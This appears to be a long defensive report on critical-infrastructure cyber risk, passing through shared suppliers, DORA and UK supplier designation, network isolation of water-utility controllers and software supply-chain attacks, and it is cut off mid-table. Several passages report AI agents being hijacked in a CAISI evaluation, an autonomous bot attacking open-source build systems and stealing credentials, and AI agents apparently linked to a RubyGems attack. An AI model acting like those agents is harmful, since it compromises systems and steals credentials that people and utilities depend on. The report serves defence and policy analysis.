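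Most operators are somewhere in between. In reliability engineering, the beta factor is the share of failures that come from a common cause. If it is 10% here, then 90% of each operator's outages have local causes, and a shared failure stops everyone once in 1,000 years. These rare failures still account for about 85% of the average harm. An operator would be unlikely to learn about them from its own records, which would show mostly local faults.

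### The CrowdStrike outage

A faulty update, not an attacker, caused the best-measured shared failure. CrowdStrike is a US security company whose Falcon software watches computers for signs of attack. Falcon does this from inside the core of Windows, where a mistake can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers an update to Falcon's detection rules. One new rule used a 21st input value, but the software supplied only 20, so Falcon read memory it should not have and crashed Windows.

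CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, under 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft. Many of them crashed again whenever they restarted, so staff had to delete the faulty file by hand on each computer. The outage hit airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres in many countries. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

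The number of computers affected is a poor guide to the damage, because CrowdStrike's customers included many large organisations that other people rely on. Customers could not choose when the outage started, but some recovered faster than others. Delta took longer than other US airlines, so the arithmetic above, in which every operator has the same outage, overstates how similar shared failures are.

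### What an attacker would add

CrowdStrike wanted to fix the problem and told its customers how. An attacker who controlled the same update system could have sent a malicious update at the worst time, such as a cold week in winter, and only to selected customers. They could also have stolen data quietly for months before breaking anything, or erased the machines so that deleting one file would not bring them back.

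The chance that a supplier is compromised also depends on how many customers it has, because attackers choose their targets. Suppose breaking into a shared supplier takes ten times as much effort as breaking into one of its 100 customers. The attacker still spends only a tenth as much effort per victim. The stolen ConnectWise credential that gave access to 173 Microsoft 365 tenants is a small example.

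In June 2024 attackers hit Synnovis, a British laboratory company that runs blood tests for hospitals in London. The UK government's *Designating critical suppliers* reports that the attack disrupted more than 11,000 appointments and operations, and that the company estimated its losses at £32.7 million. The hospitals also had to appeal urgently for blood donors.

AI weakens the protection that operators used to get from having separate suppliers. The first row of the table assumes that outages at different operators are independent. That holds for broken pumps, but an attacker running 100 copies of an AI agent could cause outages at many unrelated operators on the same night. The attacker would still need a way into each operator, and a shared supplier provides a way into all its customers at once.

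### How the EU chooses critical providers

No single operator can count its suppliers' other customers, so governments have begun to do it. The EU has got furthest, but only for finance. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, and requires each firm to keep a register of its contracts for information and communication technology (ICT) services. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the EU's three financial supervisors started from these registers to identify critical providers. In effect, they combined thousands of registers into one, which shows how many firms depend on the same provider.

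Article 31 of DORA gives four criteria for deciding which providers are critical:

- how badly a large-scale failure of the provider would affect the stability, continuity or quality of financial services;
- how important the financial firms that rely on it are;
- how far their critical functions depend on it, including through subcontractors;
- how hard it would be to replace.

The third criterion matters because a bank may not know that two of its suppliers rent their computers from the same cloud company.

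On 18 November 2025 the supervisors published a list of 19 providers (HSF Kramer, *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA*). The list includes European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Bloomberg and Tata Consultancy Services (National Technology News, *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*). The providers had a right to respond before the decision became final (Morgan Lewis, 2025).

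CrowdStrike is not on the 2025 list. It probably counts as replaceable under the fourth criterion, because a bank can buy similar software from a competitor. But replaceability depends on how much time the customer has, and no bank could have switched in the 78 minutes that mattered.

After designation, one of the three supervisors becomes the provider's Lead Overseer. It can request documents, inspect premises and examine how the provider handles security, incidents and subcontractors. Its recommendations are not binding, but the provider must say whether it will follow them and explain any refusal. If the provider withholds information or refuses an inspection, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover per day of delay, for up to six months. As a last resort, national authorities can order financial firms to stop using the provider. PayTechLaw's *European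 Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the oversight staff at about 30, which is few for 19 companies of this size. Financial firms remain responsible for their own risks, and DORA requires the most important of them to undergo simulated attacks.

### The UK's critical suppliers

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover more sectors than DORA, including energy, transport, health and drinking water. It is close to becoming law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November 2026, and the bill returns to the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

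The bill would let the regulator of each sector designate a "critical supplier" if four conditions hold:

1. The supplier provides goods or services directly to an operator of an essential service, or to a regulated digital or managed service provider.
2. It relies on network and information systems to do so.
3. An incident affecting those systems could disrupt an essential, digital or managed service.
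4. The disruption would probably have a significant impact on the economy or daily life in all or part of the UK.

The regulator must also consider whether customers could realistically get the same goods or services elsewhere, and whether other rules already deal with the risk. It must consult the supplier first, and the supplier can appeal to a tribunal.

If the fictional integrator were British, it would probably meet all four conditions. It works directly for the utilities, logs in over a network, and could be used to stop the water in 40 towns. The question about alternatives could count against designation, because other engineering firms could take over the maintenance within weeks, and a regulator thinking about the integrator failing might decide that it is replaceable. But having a replacement does not stop an attacker who already has the integrator's login. The government says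 the fourth condition includes risk introduced by the supplier's systems, and regulators would need to consider that risk when they ask about alternatives too.

The word "directly" in the first condition is also a problem, because the company that makes the integrator's remote-support software has no contract with any utility. Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Clement-Jones suggested changing the UK's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* to include suppliers that operators depend on through intermediaries. DORA's measure of how far critical functions depend on a provider already includes such chains.

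The British approach also divides the job of mapping suppliers among 12 regulators (Shelby, 2026, *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*). A supplier with three customers under each regulator might look unimportant to all 12, although its compromise would affect 36 operators. The bill requires regulators to share information with one another, which should help if they do so before deciding which suppliers to examine.

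Designated suppliers would have to manage their cyber risks and could face inspections and fines. The government will set the exact duties later, in consultation with industry, and has promised they will be no stricter than those for operators. According to Shelby, the maximum fine for serious breaches under the bill is £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The bill would also make regulated organisations report a significant incident within 24 hours and send a full report within 72 hours. This covers incidents that could have a serious effect but have not had one yet, so a supplier would have to report an intruder who had its customers' logins but had not used them. Managed service providers would also have to warn affected customers, but only after sending the full report, which could be up to three days after they discovered the problem. In the Booz Allen test,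 AI models got from the edge of an industrial network to its controllers in about 16 minutes, so a utility should write a much shorter deadline for warnings into its contract with the integrator.

Designation could make a shared supplier safer, but it wouldn't reduce the number of customers who share it. An amendment in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026) would have limited how many customers a managed service provider could have in a sector. Such a limit is attractive because, in the table, the average harm with four suppliers is about a quarter of the harm with one. However, customers over the limit would have to move to other providers, possibly small ones with weaker security, and the bill's rules for managed service providers exempt small firms.

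### US lists of assets, functions and organisations

The United States has been listing critical assets for longer, with less success. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a national database that grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006. It included nuclear power plants and dams, along with petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York entered its subway stations separately.

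Congress then asked for a shorter, classified list of assets whose loss would be catastrophic for a region or the country. By May 2021 the list had 1,404 entries. The government judged each nominated asset by deaths, economic loss, how long a mass evacuation would last, and effects on national security. Because this method judges assets one at a time, it tends to miss shared suppliers. Losing one small waterworks would not reach any of the thresholds, and the list had no entry for losing 40 at once. CISA officials have acknowledged that many small losses might add up to a national one. In 2022 interviews by GAO, Congress's auditor, nine of 12 CISA officials and all ten infrastructure stakeholders doubted the programme's relevance and usefulness.

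In 2019 CISA tried starting from functions instead of assets. Its *National Critical Functions* defines these as functions of government and business so vital that their disruption, corruption or dysfunction would have a debilitating effect on the country. The 55 functions include supplying water and providing identity management. Including corruption is useful because it covers systems that keep running under an attacker's control. But somebody still has to work out which companies each function depends on.

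The next list, of systemically important entities, was meant to do that. In 2021 Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said the agency was looking at economic centrality, network centrality and dominance in the critical functions, according to ExecutiveGov (2021). PageRank and betweenness are both measures of network centrality. A presidential memorandum made the category official in 2024. CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* says it covers critical infrastructure whose disruption or malfunction could cause cascading harm of national importance.

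The list is not public. SealingTech's *National Infrastructure Priority Status* says that organisations on it get priority access to information about risks. Unlike DORA or the British bill, the memorandum did not itself impose security duties on them, though some have duties under their sector's rules.

The future of the list is uncertain. In 2025 the Trump administration ended the legal framework for confidential talks between government and infrastructure companies, and began moving responsibility to the states. A state government would struggle to notice a supplier whose customers are spread over 30 states. Montgomery (2026), who ran the staff of the commission that first proposed the category, told a House subcommittee in April that CISA was operating at less than half capacity.

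### Objections

A published list shows attackers which companies to target. This adds little risk for Amazon or Microsoft, since every attacker knows that many banks use them, but more for the fictional integrator, which few people outside the water industry have heard of. The full register of which operators use which supplier would be far more useful to an attacker than the names alone. So it seems reasonable to publish the names of the biggest providers, as the EU does, and keep the registers and the names of small specialised suppliers confidential. Each small supplier and its customers should still know that it is on the list.

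Too much secrecy also causes problems. In August 2026 the British government proposed powers to ban risky technology vendors from critical sectors. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reports that ministers would not have to name the vendor publicly or send it a copy of the order. Other operators might then keep buying from the vendor, and it would find it hard to challenge a decision it had not seen.

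Designation is also expensive, and customers will bear some of the cost through higher prices. A small integrator might stop serving water utilities because of the paperwork, leaving more of them dependent on the remaining firms. The British government expects to designate small companies only in limited circumstances. It gives examples in which designation could have limited or prevented the harm from an attack on a cloud company, but they are hypothetical. Preventing one attack like the one on Synnovis would cover the cost of many inspections, but EU oversight started only in 2026, so there is no real evidence yet that it prevents outages.

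Many important suppliers are in other countries, so DORA acts on their customers. Financial firms may use a designated provider from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months. The vendor bans in the British bill would work similarly, with ministers giving orders to operators in the UK. Acting on customers works when they have an alternative. An order to stop using the only supplier of a control system would cause the damage the regulator wanted to prevent, and the supplier would know this. The same problem would arise with the few companies that provide the leading AI models.

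Open-source projects are the hardest suppliers to regulate. Volunteers maintain many of the libraries that operators depend on. They have no contract with the operators, no turnover on which to base a fine and often no company to inspect, and fining them would mostly encourage them to stop maintaining the libraries. The British bill covers only suppliers that provide services directly to an operator, which these volunteers do not do, and DORA applies to companies that sell ICT services.

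Regulators can instead put the duty on companies that sell products containing the library. For the fictional utility, the duty would fall on the maker of the monitoring server, which chose the logging library and makes money from the product. But if 500 manufacturers use the same library, each would have to check it separately, and none would be responsible for helping the two or three people who maintain it.

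## Isolating and hardening the systems that control equipment

The fictional utility cannot make its integrator more careful or rewrite the logging library inside its monitoring server, but it can limit how much an intruder could reach through either. There are many ways to do this, and some hold up much better than others against an attacker with the resources to keep trying.

### The arithmetic of persistence

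If each attempt to break in succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Therefore

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Attempts | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 0.5% | 0 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 39% | 0 |
| 50,000 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 0 |

A person working by hand might give up after 50 attempts, so a control that limits each attempt to a 0.1% chance of success would usually stop them. A hundred AI agents making 50 attempts each would almost certainly get in. If the utility bought a control that cut the chance of success per attempt tenfold, the attacker could cancel the improvement by making ten times as many attempts.

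Controls like these make an attack take more effort. They are worth having because many criminals will look for an easier victim, but AI agents keep reducing the effort required. A barrier removes the route, so the chance of success by that route is zero however many attempts the attacker makes. Most real barriers depend on a condition, such as nobody plugging an office cable into the plant's network, and the operator has to keep checking that it still holds.

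The formula is right only if attempts are independent and all have the same chance of success. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes a test in which the chance differed between tasks. Researchers at CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tried to trick an AI agent running on a 2024 model into doing five harmful tasks. Their average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each task and 80% with 25. If every task had had a 57% chance, at least one of 25 independent attempts would almost certainly have succeeded. The average stayed lower because some tasks were much harder than others.

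The same can happen with water utilities. Suppose ten utilities out of 100 have a forgotten modem that gives each attempt a 1% chance, and the other 90 have no way in. The average chance is still 0.1%, but after 5,000 attempts on each utility the attacker would be inside ten of them, rather than the 99 expected if every utility had a 0.1% chance.

The chance of success can also change during an attack. It rises if the attacker's software learns from each failure and drops to zero if staff notice the attack and disconnect the system.

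### Taking controllers off the internet

Two official documents cover most of the defences. An August 2026 advisory from NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA gives owners of Siemens controllers seven steps: list the controllers, patch them, keep them off the internet, tighten access, monitor, turn off unused features, and ask Siemens about the particular model. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in January 2026 by Britain's NCSC with partners from six other countries, covers connections to equipment of any make.

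Patching comes early in the Siemens list, but a small utility may have no spare system for testing updates. The other measures then have to protect controllers that still have known flaws.

An attacker who finds a controller through an internet scanning service can start attacking it immediately, from anywhere. The NCSC recommends that all connections start from inside the plant. The operator can then set its firewall to refuse every connection that starts outside, which leaves no open port for a scanner to find.

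Operators can easily believe they have done this when they haven't. The NCSC suggests that they scan for their own devices with the same kind of tool that attackers use, and check every internet address the organisation owns, including those it thinks are idle. The fictional utility would still miss the modem in its pumping station, because the modem's address belongs to a mobile phone company. The utility would have to ask the integrator for the addresses of any connections the integrator provides.

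Taking controllers off the internet doesn't stop an attacker who gets into the office network through a careless employee and moves on from there.

### Dividing the network

Segmentation divides a network into zones and limits the traffic between them. The NCSC gives the example of a flat network, in which every device can reach every other, so a contractor who connects to service one machine can reach all of them. In a finely segmented network, a sensor can communicate only with its own controller.

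How well isolation works depends on what enforces it. The cheapest way is to change the settings of switches and routers that the office and the plant already share. Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC, 2026) calls such settings "minimally effective" and accepts them only as a temporary step, in guidance published jointly with CISA (2026) in July. They are weak because an attacker who takes over the switch, or the account that manages it, can change them. On AISI's Zero Energy range, AI models crossed a network whose parts had separate accounts, although a mistake in the router helped them.

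Physical separation means that the controller network shares no switch, router or server with any other network, and that nobody can control its backup power from the office. The ACSC considers physical isolation the most effective protection.

Running the office and controller networks on separate cables does not fully isolate them if they still share services. The ACSC lists logins, name lookup, clocks, backups and storage among the things that commonly connect them. If the controller network checks passwords on an office server, an attacker on that server may have a way in, and the controller network may stop working when staff cut the link.

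Utilities with pumping stations spread over many miles often have to rent links from a telephone company. The ACSC tells them to treat these links as hostile and to encrypt the traffic with a dedicated device rather than the encryption built into industrial equipment.

Boundary equipment needs more care than the equipment behind it. Engineers can usually update or replace a firewall without stopping a pump, so the NCSC wants operators to keep firewalls up to date and warns them never to rely on an obsolete device to enforce security.

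### One-way gateways

A data diode physically allows data to travel in only one direction. In a typical optical version, the sending side has a light source but no detector, and the receiving side has only a detector. A plant can use one to send its readings to the office without letting anything back in. A mistake in the settings can't reverse the flow, and an attacker can't push a command back through it, however many times they try. The agencies recommend one-way gateways for the link to a historian, the database that stores a plant's past readings.

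A data diode lets data travel in only one direction. Many ordinary connections need a reply to confirm that data arrived, so a badly fitted diode can break the system it protects. A diode that only lets data out of the plant also rules out remote repairs. Some engineers get round these limits by fitting a second diode in the opposite direction, with software to coordinate the two, but the NCSC advises against this because it lets untrusted data reach the plant. Diodes do not inspect the data they carry, so one that points into the plant will let malware through.

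People have to carry files across the gap, usually on a USB stick or a laptop. The ACSC lists infected removable media among the risks of isolated systems, and adds that the computers used to check such media may miss updates.

### Remote access only when someone needs it

If an integrator's login is always enabled, attackers can try it at any time. The NCSC recommends just-in-time access, which staff switch on for a particular job and switch off afterwards. Suppose the utility's integrator needs access for four hours a month. Of 5,000 attempts spread evenly over the month, about 27 would come while the connection was open. If each of those had a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the attacker's chance of getting in would be under 3%, compared with 99% if the connection were always open.

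During those four hours, the integrator should connect to a gateway in a buffer zone between the plant and the outside world, which relays the session to the controller. Staff can watch, record and end the session there. Using one gateway for all suppliers leaves only one to maintain, but a flaw in it would expose the plant to anyone who could reach it, so the NCSC insists on regular updates.

Both documents call for multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. The NCSC asks for a kind that resists phishing, such as a physical security key, because a fake login page can collect both a password and a texted code.

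These measures work well against an attacker who has only stolen the integrator's password, but they do much less against one who has taken over the integrator's computer. That attacker can wait for the engineer to log in with a security key and then use the same session.

Another gap is the emergency account that many plants keep for safety incidents, which bypasses the normal checks. The NCSC wants the security team's most serious alarm to go off whenever anyone tries to use this account.

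### Allowlisting and write protection

The agencies recommend allowlisting for engineering workstations, the computers that program the controllers, so that they run only software on an approved list. This should stop most of the AI-written scripts in the Siemens campaign, because a script that isn't on the list can't run, however it is disguised. Allowlisting fails if the list includes a scripting tool that will run any script.

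The agencies also recommend that controllers accept programming connections only from the addresses of approved workstations. This protection is weaker because a capable attacker can fake an address. With either measure, someone who takes over an approved workstation can use its approved software to do harm.

Siemens controllers have protection levels that require a password to change the program or to read it. The agencies want owners to turn on these protections and turn off built-in web servers and unused protocols. A password only slows an attacker down, and does less if the integrator uses the same one for all its customers. An attacker who exploits a flaw to run code on the controller, as in the Forescout test, may bypass the password entirely.

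Some makes of controller also have a key switch that blocks new programs until someone turns it by hand, which almost rules out remote reprogramming. But the controller usually still accepts routine commands such as new set points, because the control room needs to send them. An attacker who can send commands could therefore still raise the chlorine set point to a harmful level.

### Watching for unusual commands

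Industrial networks are easier to monitor than offices because they do the same things every day. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA list signs that something is wrong, including:

- commands from a computer that doesn't normally program controllers;
- changes to a controller with no matching work order;
- activity at night, or too regular to come from a person;
- connections from countries where the operator has no supplier.

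Even poor monitoring helps a great deal against an attacker who needs many attempts. Suppose staff notice a share q of the failed attempts, and shut the attacker out for good when they do. Then

chance of getting in first = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and staff notice 1% of failures, an attacker with unlimited attempts gets in before being noticed 9% of the time. If staff notice 10% of failures, that falls to 1%.

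Real results will be worse because attackers come back by other routes. The formula also holds only if someone acts on the alarm in time. AI agents can reach the controllers within minutes, as in the Booz Allen test, so an alert read the next morning comes too late. According to the NCSC, plants sometimes turn alerts off during planned maintenance to avoid false alarms, and an attacker could attack during that period or forge the paperwork for such work.

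The NCSC also warns against using anomaly detection instead of blocking commands that the plant never needs. Intrusion prevention systems block suspicious traffic automatically and react faster than people, but a false alarm could stop a legitimate command to a pump. Many engineers will therefore want to use them only at the boundary of the plant.

### Limits that survive a compromise

An attacker who controls a PLC can send any command the PLC can send, so the remaining protection has to come from the equipment itself. CCE, the Idaho National Laboratory method, is a way to look for this kind of protection.

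At a waterworks, the size of a chemical pump limits how strong the dose can get, and the size of the tank it draws from limits how long an overdose can last. Many plants fill a small tank each day for that reason. The pump's limit is weaker when less water is flowing. If the flow drops to a quarter of its daytime rate at night, a pump that could only double the daytime dose could give eight times the normal dose.

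Limiting the pump's size doesn't stop an attacker from dosing too little chlorine. To guard against that, the utility needs an independent chlorine sensor wired directly to a relay that stops the water supply when the reading is outside safe limits. An attacker could still cause an outage, but customers wouldn't drink untreated water. With these limits in place, the utility would have less reason to weight dosing higher in its access reach column than in its failure loss column.

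Larger plants use safety instrumented systems, separate controllers whose only function is to shut a process down when it becomes dangerous. They protect against attackers only if they are truly separate from the ordinary control system. The attackers in the Siemens campaign are also targeting F-series safety controllers, which can run ordinary control and safety functions in one device. In 2017, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant put malware on the safety controllers and were discovered after it accidentally shut down the plant. Simpler protections, such as float switches and pressure relief valves, have no software to attack.

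### Running without the network, or by hand

If an attack is under way or seems likely, an operator may want to disconnect the plant from outside networks. Uncompromised controllers keep running their control loops after the connection is cut. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* reports that CISA wants operators to be able to work safely in isolation for weeks or months.

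ASD's ACSC gives a plan for a fictitious electricity company that cuts connections in stages:

1. Staff working from home lose access to the plant's systems.
2. Staff in the office lose remote access to them too.
3. The company cuts every link between the plant and other networks.
4. It cuts the less important links to other plants.
5. It isolates the vital systems completely.

The company should decide in advance what would trigger each stage. The ACSC recommends keeping a paper copy of the plan and testing all the vital systems together, because testing one alone may not reveal the dependencies they share. An isolated plant misses security updates, and its staff see less of what is happening elsewhere. In a widespread attack, operators would also compete for the same engineers, fuel and chemicals. In the fictional utility's case, 40 towns might call the same integrator on the same day.

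If an attacker has already changed the controllers, isolation comes too late and staff have to run the equipment by hand. The NCSC tells operators to have a clear and tested procedure for doing this. The hand controls must bypass the compromised equipment. A switch wired to a pump's motor does, but a "manual" button on a screen may send its command through the compromised PLC. Staff also need gauges and chlorine test kits because they can't trust the displays.

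Manual operation is hard to sustain. Keeping one person at a pumping station around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or more than four full-time jobs, so a utility with six stations would need about 25 people. It could manage with fewer of its own staff if simple float switches ran some of the stations, or if neighbouring utilities lent workers.

### The integrator and the monitoring server

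The fictional utility can compare changes using access reach, the weighted share of outcomes an attacker could affect. The scores are out of 24, and each row assumes the utility has already made the changes in the rows above it.

| Change | Dependency affected | Reach before | Reach after | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way gateway from the controllers to the monitoring server | Monitoring server and logging library | 23 | 3 | Staff can't close a valve from the alarm screen |
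| Separate logins for the controller network | Identity service | 24 | 4 | A second set of accounts to maintain |
| Dosing controllers on their own network, with no remote access | Integrator | 20 | 10 | The integrator has to visit to work on dosing |
| Integrator's remaining access off except for booked jobs | Integrator | 10 | 10 during jobs, otherwise 0 | Someone has to open and close each session |

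The gateway is the best single change. The NCSC likewise recommends that monitoring systems should observe a plant but not control it. The gateway also makes the utility less vulnerable to the next flaw like the one in Log4j, which would disable the leak alarms but not the water supply. However, someone will miss being able to operate the valves from the monitoring system and might quietly connect a cable to restore that control.

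Separate logins also reduce the identity service's failure loss from 24 to 4, because a cloud outage no longer stops the pumps. But the system that checks the new logins becomes a dependency too, with a reach of 20.

Booked sessions help the other towns too. If each of the integrator's 40 customers opened its connection for four hours a month at random times, someone who stole the integrator's login would have about a 20% chance of finding any of them open at a given moment. An attacker who stayed hidden for a month could still reach all 40 as their connections opened. Booking also can't limit access through the modem in the pumping station until somebody finds it.

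### Whether small utilities can afford it

*The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, CyberScoop, 2026) reports that some 45,000 US water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, and that about 80% of US water systems lack basic protections. Many small systems have no money, staff or expertise for security, and they often fall outside the authority of the EPA, which regulates drinking water. In 2023 the agency tried to extend existing rules to cybersecurity, but dropped the effort after legal challenges and opposition from the water sector.

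Small utilities can easily take some of these measures but would struggle with others. Disconnecting a controller from the internet, changing its password, turning its key switch to run mode and asking the integrator to disable an unused login takes a few hours. A one-way gateway or a second network is a substantial expense, and a utility with two employees can't provide round-the-clock monitoring. Several of the inexpensive measures are close to being outright barriers to attack, and a small utility is also more likely to have someone who still knows how to run the pumps by hand.

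A utility with little money should probably start with the internet connections and the integrator's access, then fit physical limits to the dosing equipment, and leave monitoring until last unless somebody provides it free.

### Support since October 2026

Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, announced the Community Cyber Resilience Foundation on 20 October. Greig (2026) reports in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* that it will support up to 500 US water, electricity and gas utilities with annual revenue under $100 million. The founders say 97% of utilities fall below that threshold. Dragos supplies tools that identify the devices on a network and their vulnerabilities, Accenture installs the tools, and SANS trains the staff. The programme has no time limit and no government involvement.

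The $10 million comes to $20,000 per utility, probably including software and labour at values set by the companies that provide them. That could pay for most of the cheap measures and some of the expensive ones. But there are 45,000 small water systems alone, about 90 times the number of utilities covered, and giving each the same sum would cost $900 million. The Water Safety Shield Act, a bill in the US Senate, proposes $600 million a year for water cybersecurity. The founders also sell security services, so some participants may become customers, though a utility that would otherwise have no monitoring might not mind.

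Anthropic launched its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program on 8 October. It offers Claude models, on-site engineers and threat research to companies that protect operational technology, rather than directly to utilities. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) lists 11 founding partners, including Dragos and the PLC maker Rockwell Automation. Anthropic is starting with a small group to learn what works. It has not published how many utilities will benefit or how much it will spend. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) notes that Anthropic did not specify who will pay for the computing.

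In June Anthropic offered state, local and tribal governments $15 million in credits for its models, with up to $100,000 for each smaller government (StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*). That would cover 150 governments if each received the maximum. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to protecting essential services around the world, including subsidised access to its models for water systems, electricity providers and local governments (Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks*, 2026).

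One doubt about all of these is whether a lack of AI was the problem. Anthropic concedes part of this in its announcement, quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*: "Critical infrastructure is hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix." Anthropic (2026) also writes that its earlier project, which gave selected organisations early access to its models, found many vulnerabilities but did not reduce cyber risk enough.

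Finding more flaws helps little if the plant can't install the fixes, and Sabin writes that it is unclear how Anthropic's partners will test and install the fixes without disrupting utilities. Similarly, James Lyne, who runs SANS, says his own industry's products don't protect a utility whose staff can't use them.

Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky want smaller systems to get hands-on help, with federal support. A few days before the two programmes were announced, they wrote that efforts such as federal guidance and a Texas pilot scheme, in which security companies look for weaknesses at no charge to the utilities, were well intentioned but did not address the underlying causes. Neither October programme changes the EPA's powers or gives a small town a permanent budget.

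AI could still save a small utility some expensive labor, although someone would have to go to the pumping station to unplug the modem. A model could find a firewall rule that lets the office network reach the dosing controllers, compare controller changes with work orders, or draft an isolation plan for an engineer to correct.

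## Controlling which software gets in

A one-way gateway would limit what a bad version of the logging library could do at the fictional utility, but it wouldn't keep the bad version out. Volunteers publish a new version of the library, the maker of the monitoring server builds it into the next release of its product, and the server installs that release automatically.

Attackers use the same route. They take over a maintainer's account, or the build system that turns source code into a finished package, and publish a version that works as before but also does something harmful. Automatic updates then install it without anyone at the utility clicking on anything.

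### The xz Utils backdoor

xz Utils is a free compression tool found on most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping its volunteer maintainer and earned the right to publish releases. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two versions with a backdoor. It would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many servers through SSH, the program administrators use to log in remotely.

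Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor about five weeks after the first bad release, because his SSH logins were taking half a second too long. By then it had reached mostly test editions of Linux. The stable editions adopt new versions slowly, which protected their users.

### The npm worm

In September 2025 a worm, a program that spreads by itself, began moving through npm, the JavaScript package collection. According to CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), the malware searched a developer's computer for passwords and access keys, sent them to the attacker, logged in to npm as that developer, and published infected versions of the developer's other packages. The worm, nicknamed Shai-Hulud, infected more than 500 packages. TAG Security's *Shai-Hulud Self-Replicating Worm* credits the discovery to Socket, a company that scans packages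 for malware.

Attackers have reused the design several times since. In six minutes on 11 May 2026, they published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of tools for building websites. Outside researchers noticed within about 20 minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), but the worm still spread to more than 170 packages.

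It also infected two OpenAI employees' computers. The attackers took some credentials from code repositories that also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no sign of misuse, but the company replaced the certificates and required Mac users to update their apps.

In August a variant called ChainDrop got into packages with two billion installs a month. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, counts just over 400 packages, while TechRadar's headline is *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. In September the worm got past npm's malware scanning in four more releases, although researchers had already documented its code (Woollacott, 2026, *Is Shai-Hulud back?*).

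### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use AI models from many companies. On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two versions that stole passwords, cloud keys and other credentials. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner they ran in their build process. Attackers had already compromised Trivy. Its owner, Aqua Security (2026), says it did not fully contain an earlier theft of credentials, and that the attackers used their remaining access to distribute malicious versions of Trivy.

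A bug in the malware led to its discovery. The malware launched again every time Python started, and the copies multiplied until they crashed a computer at FutureSearch, a company that makes AI research tools. Better-written malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that a plugin for Cursor, an AI code editor, had installed LiteLLM there.

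Accounts of its reach differ. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in 2 hours 32 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counts 46,996 in 46 minutes, and the maintainers say the versions were available for about 40 minutes. The download rates are similar, so the accounts mostly disagree about when the versions were removed. PyPI is probably right, since it removed them. The number of victims is harder to estimate, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

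### Where AI played a part

In late February 2026, an autonomous AI bot called hackerbot-claw spent a week attacking the build systems of open-source projects, including some at Microsoft and Datadog. Sharma (2026) reports that it used five techniques and stole a credential that allowed changes to the code of one of the most popular projects on GitHub, where most open-source developers keep their code. Trivy was reportedly another victim. If so, the bot may have helped make the later attack on LiteLLM possible, though a different group may have carried out that attack.

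The victims were using AI tools too. The Cursor plugin brought in LiteLLM, and a FutureSearch engineer traced the crash with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Datadog, which receives nearly 10,000 proposed code changes a week, uses language models to look for malicious ones. Malware can also use a victim's own AI tools. Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* describes an earlier attack in which malware tried to use AI programs on the infected machine for reconnaissance.

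In May 2026 RubyGems, the collection of software packages for the Ruby language, suspended new registrations because of what looked like malicious activity. Researchers believe OpenAI's agents were responsible, according to *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). OpenAI was still investigating in September.

### What each control would have stopped

The table shows which controls would have protected an organisation that installed the affected packages. It does not include removing dependencies, which protects against any attack on a package the organisation can do without.

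| Control | xz Utils (2024) | npm worm (September 2025) | LiteLLM (March 2026) | npm worm (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
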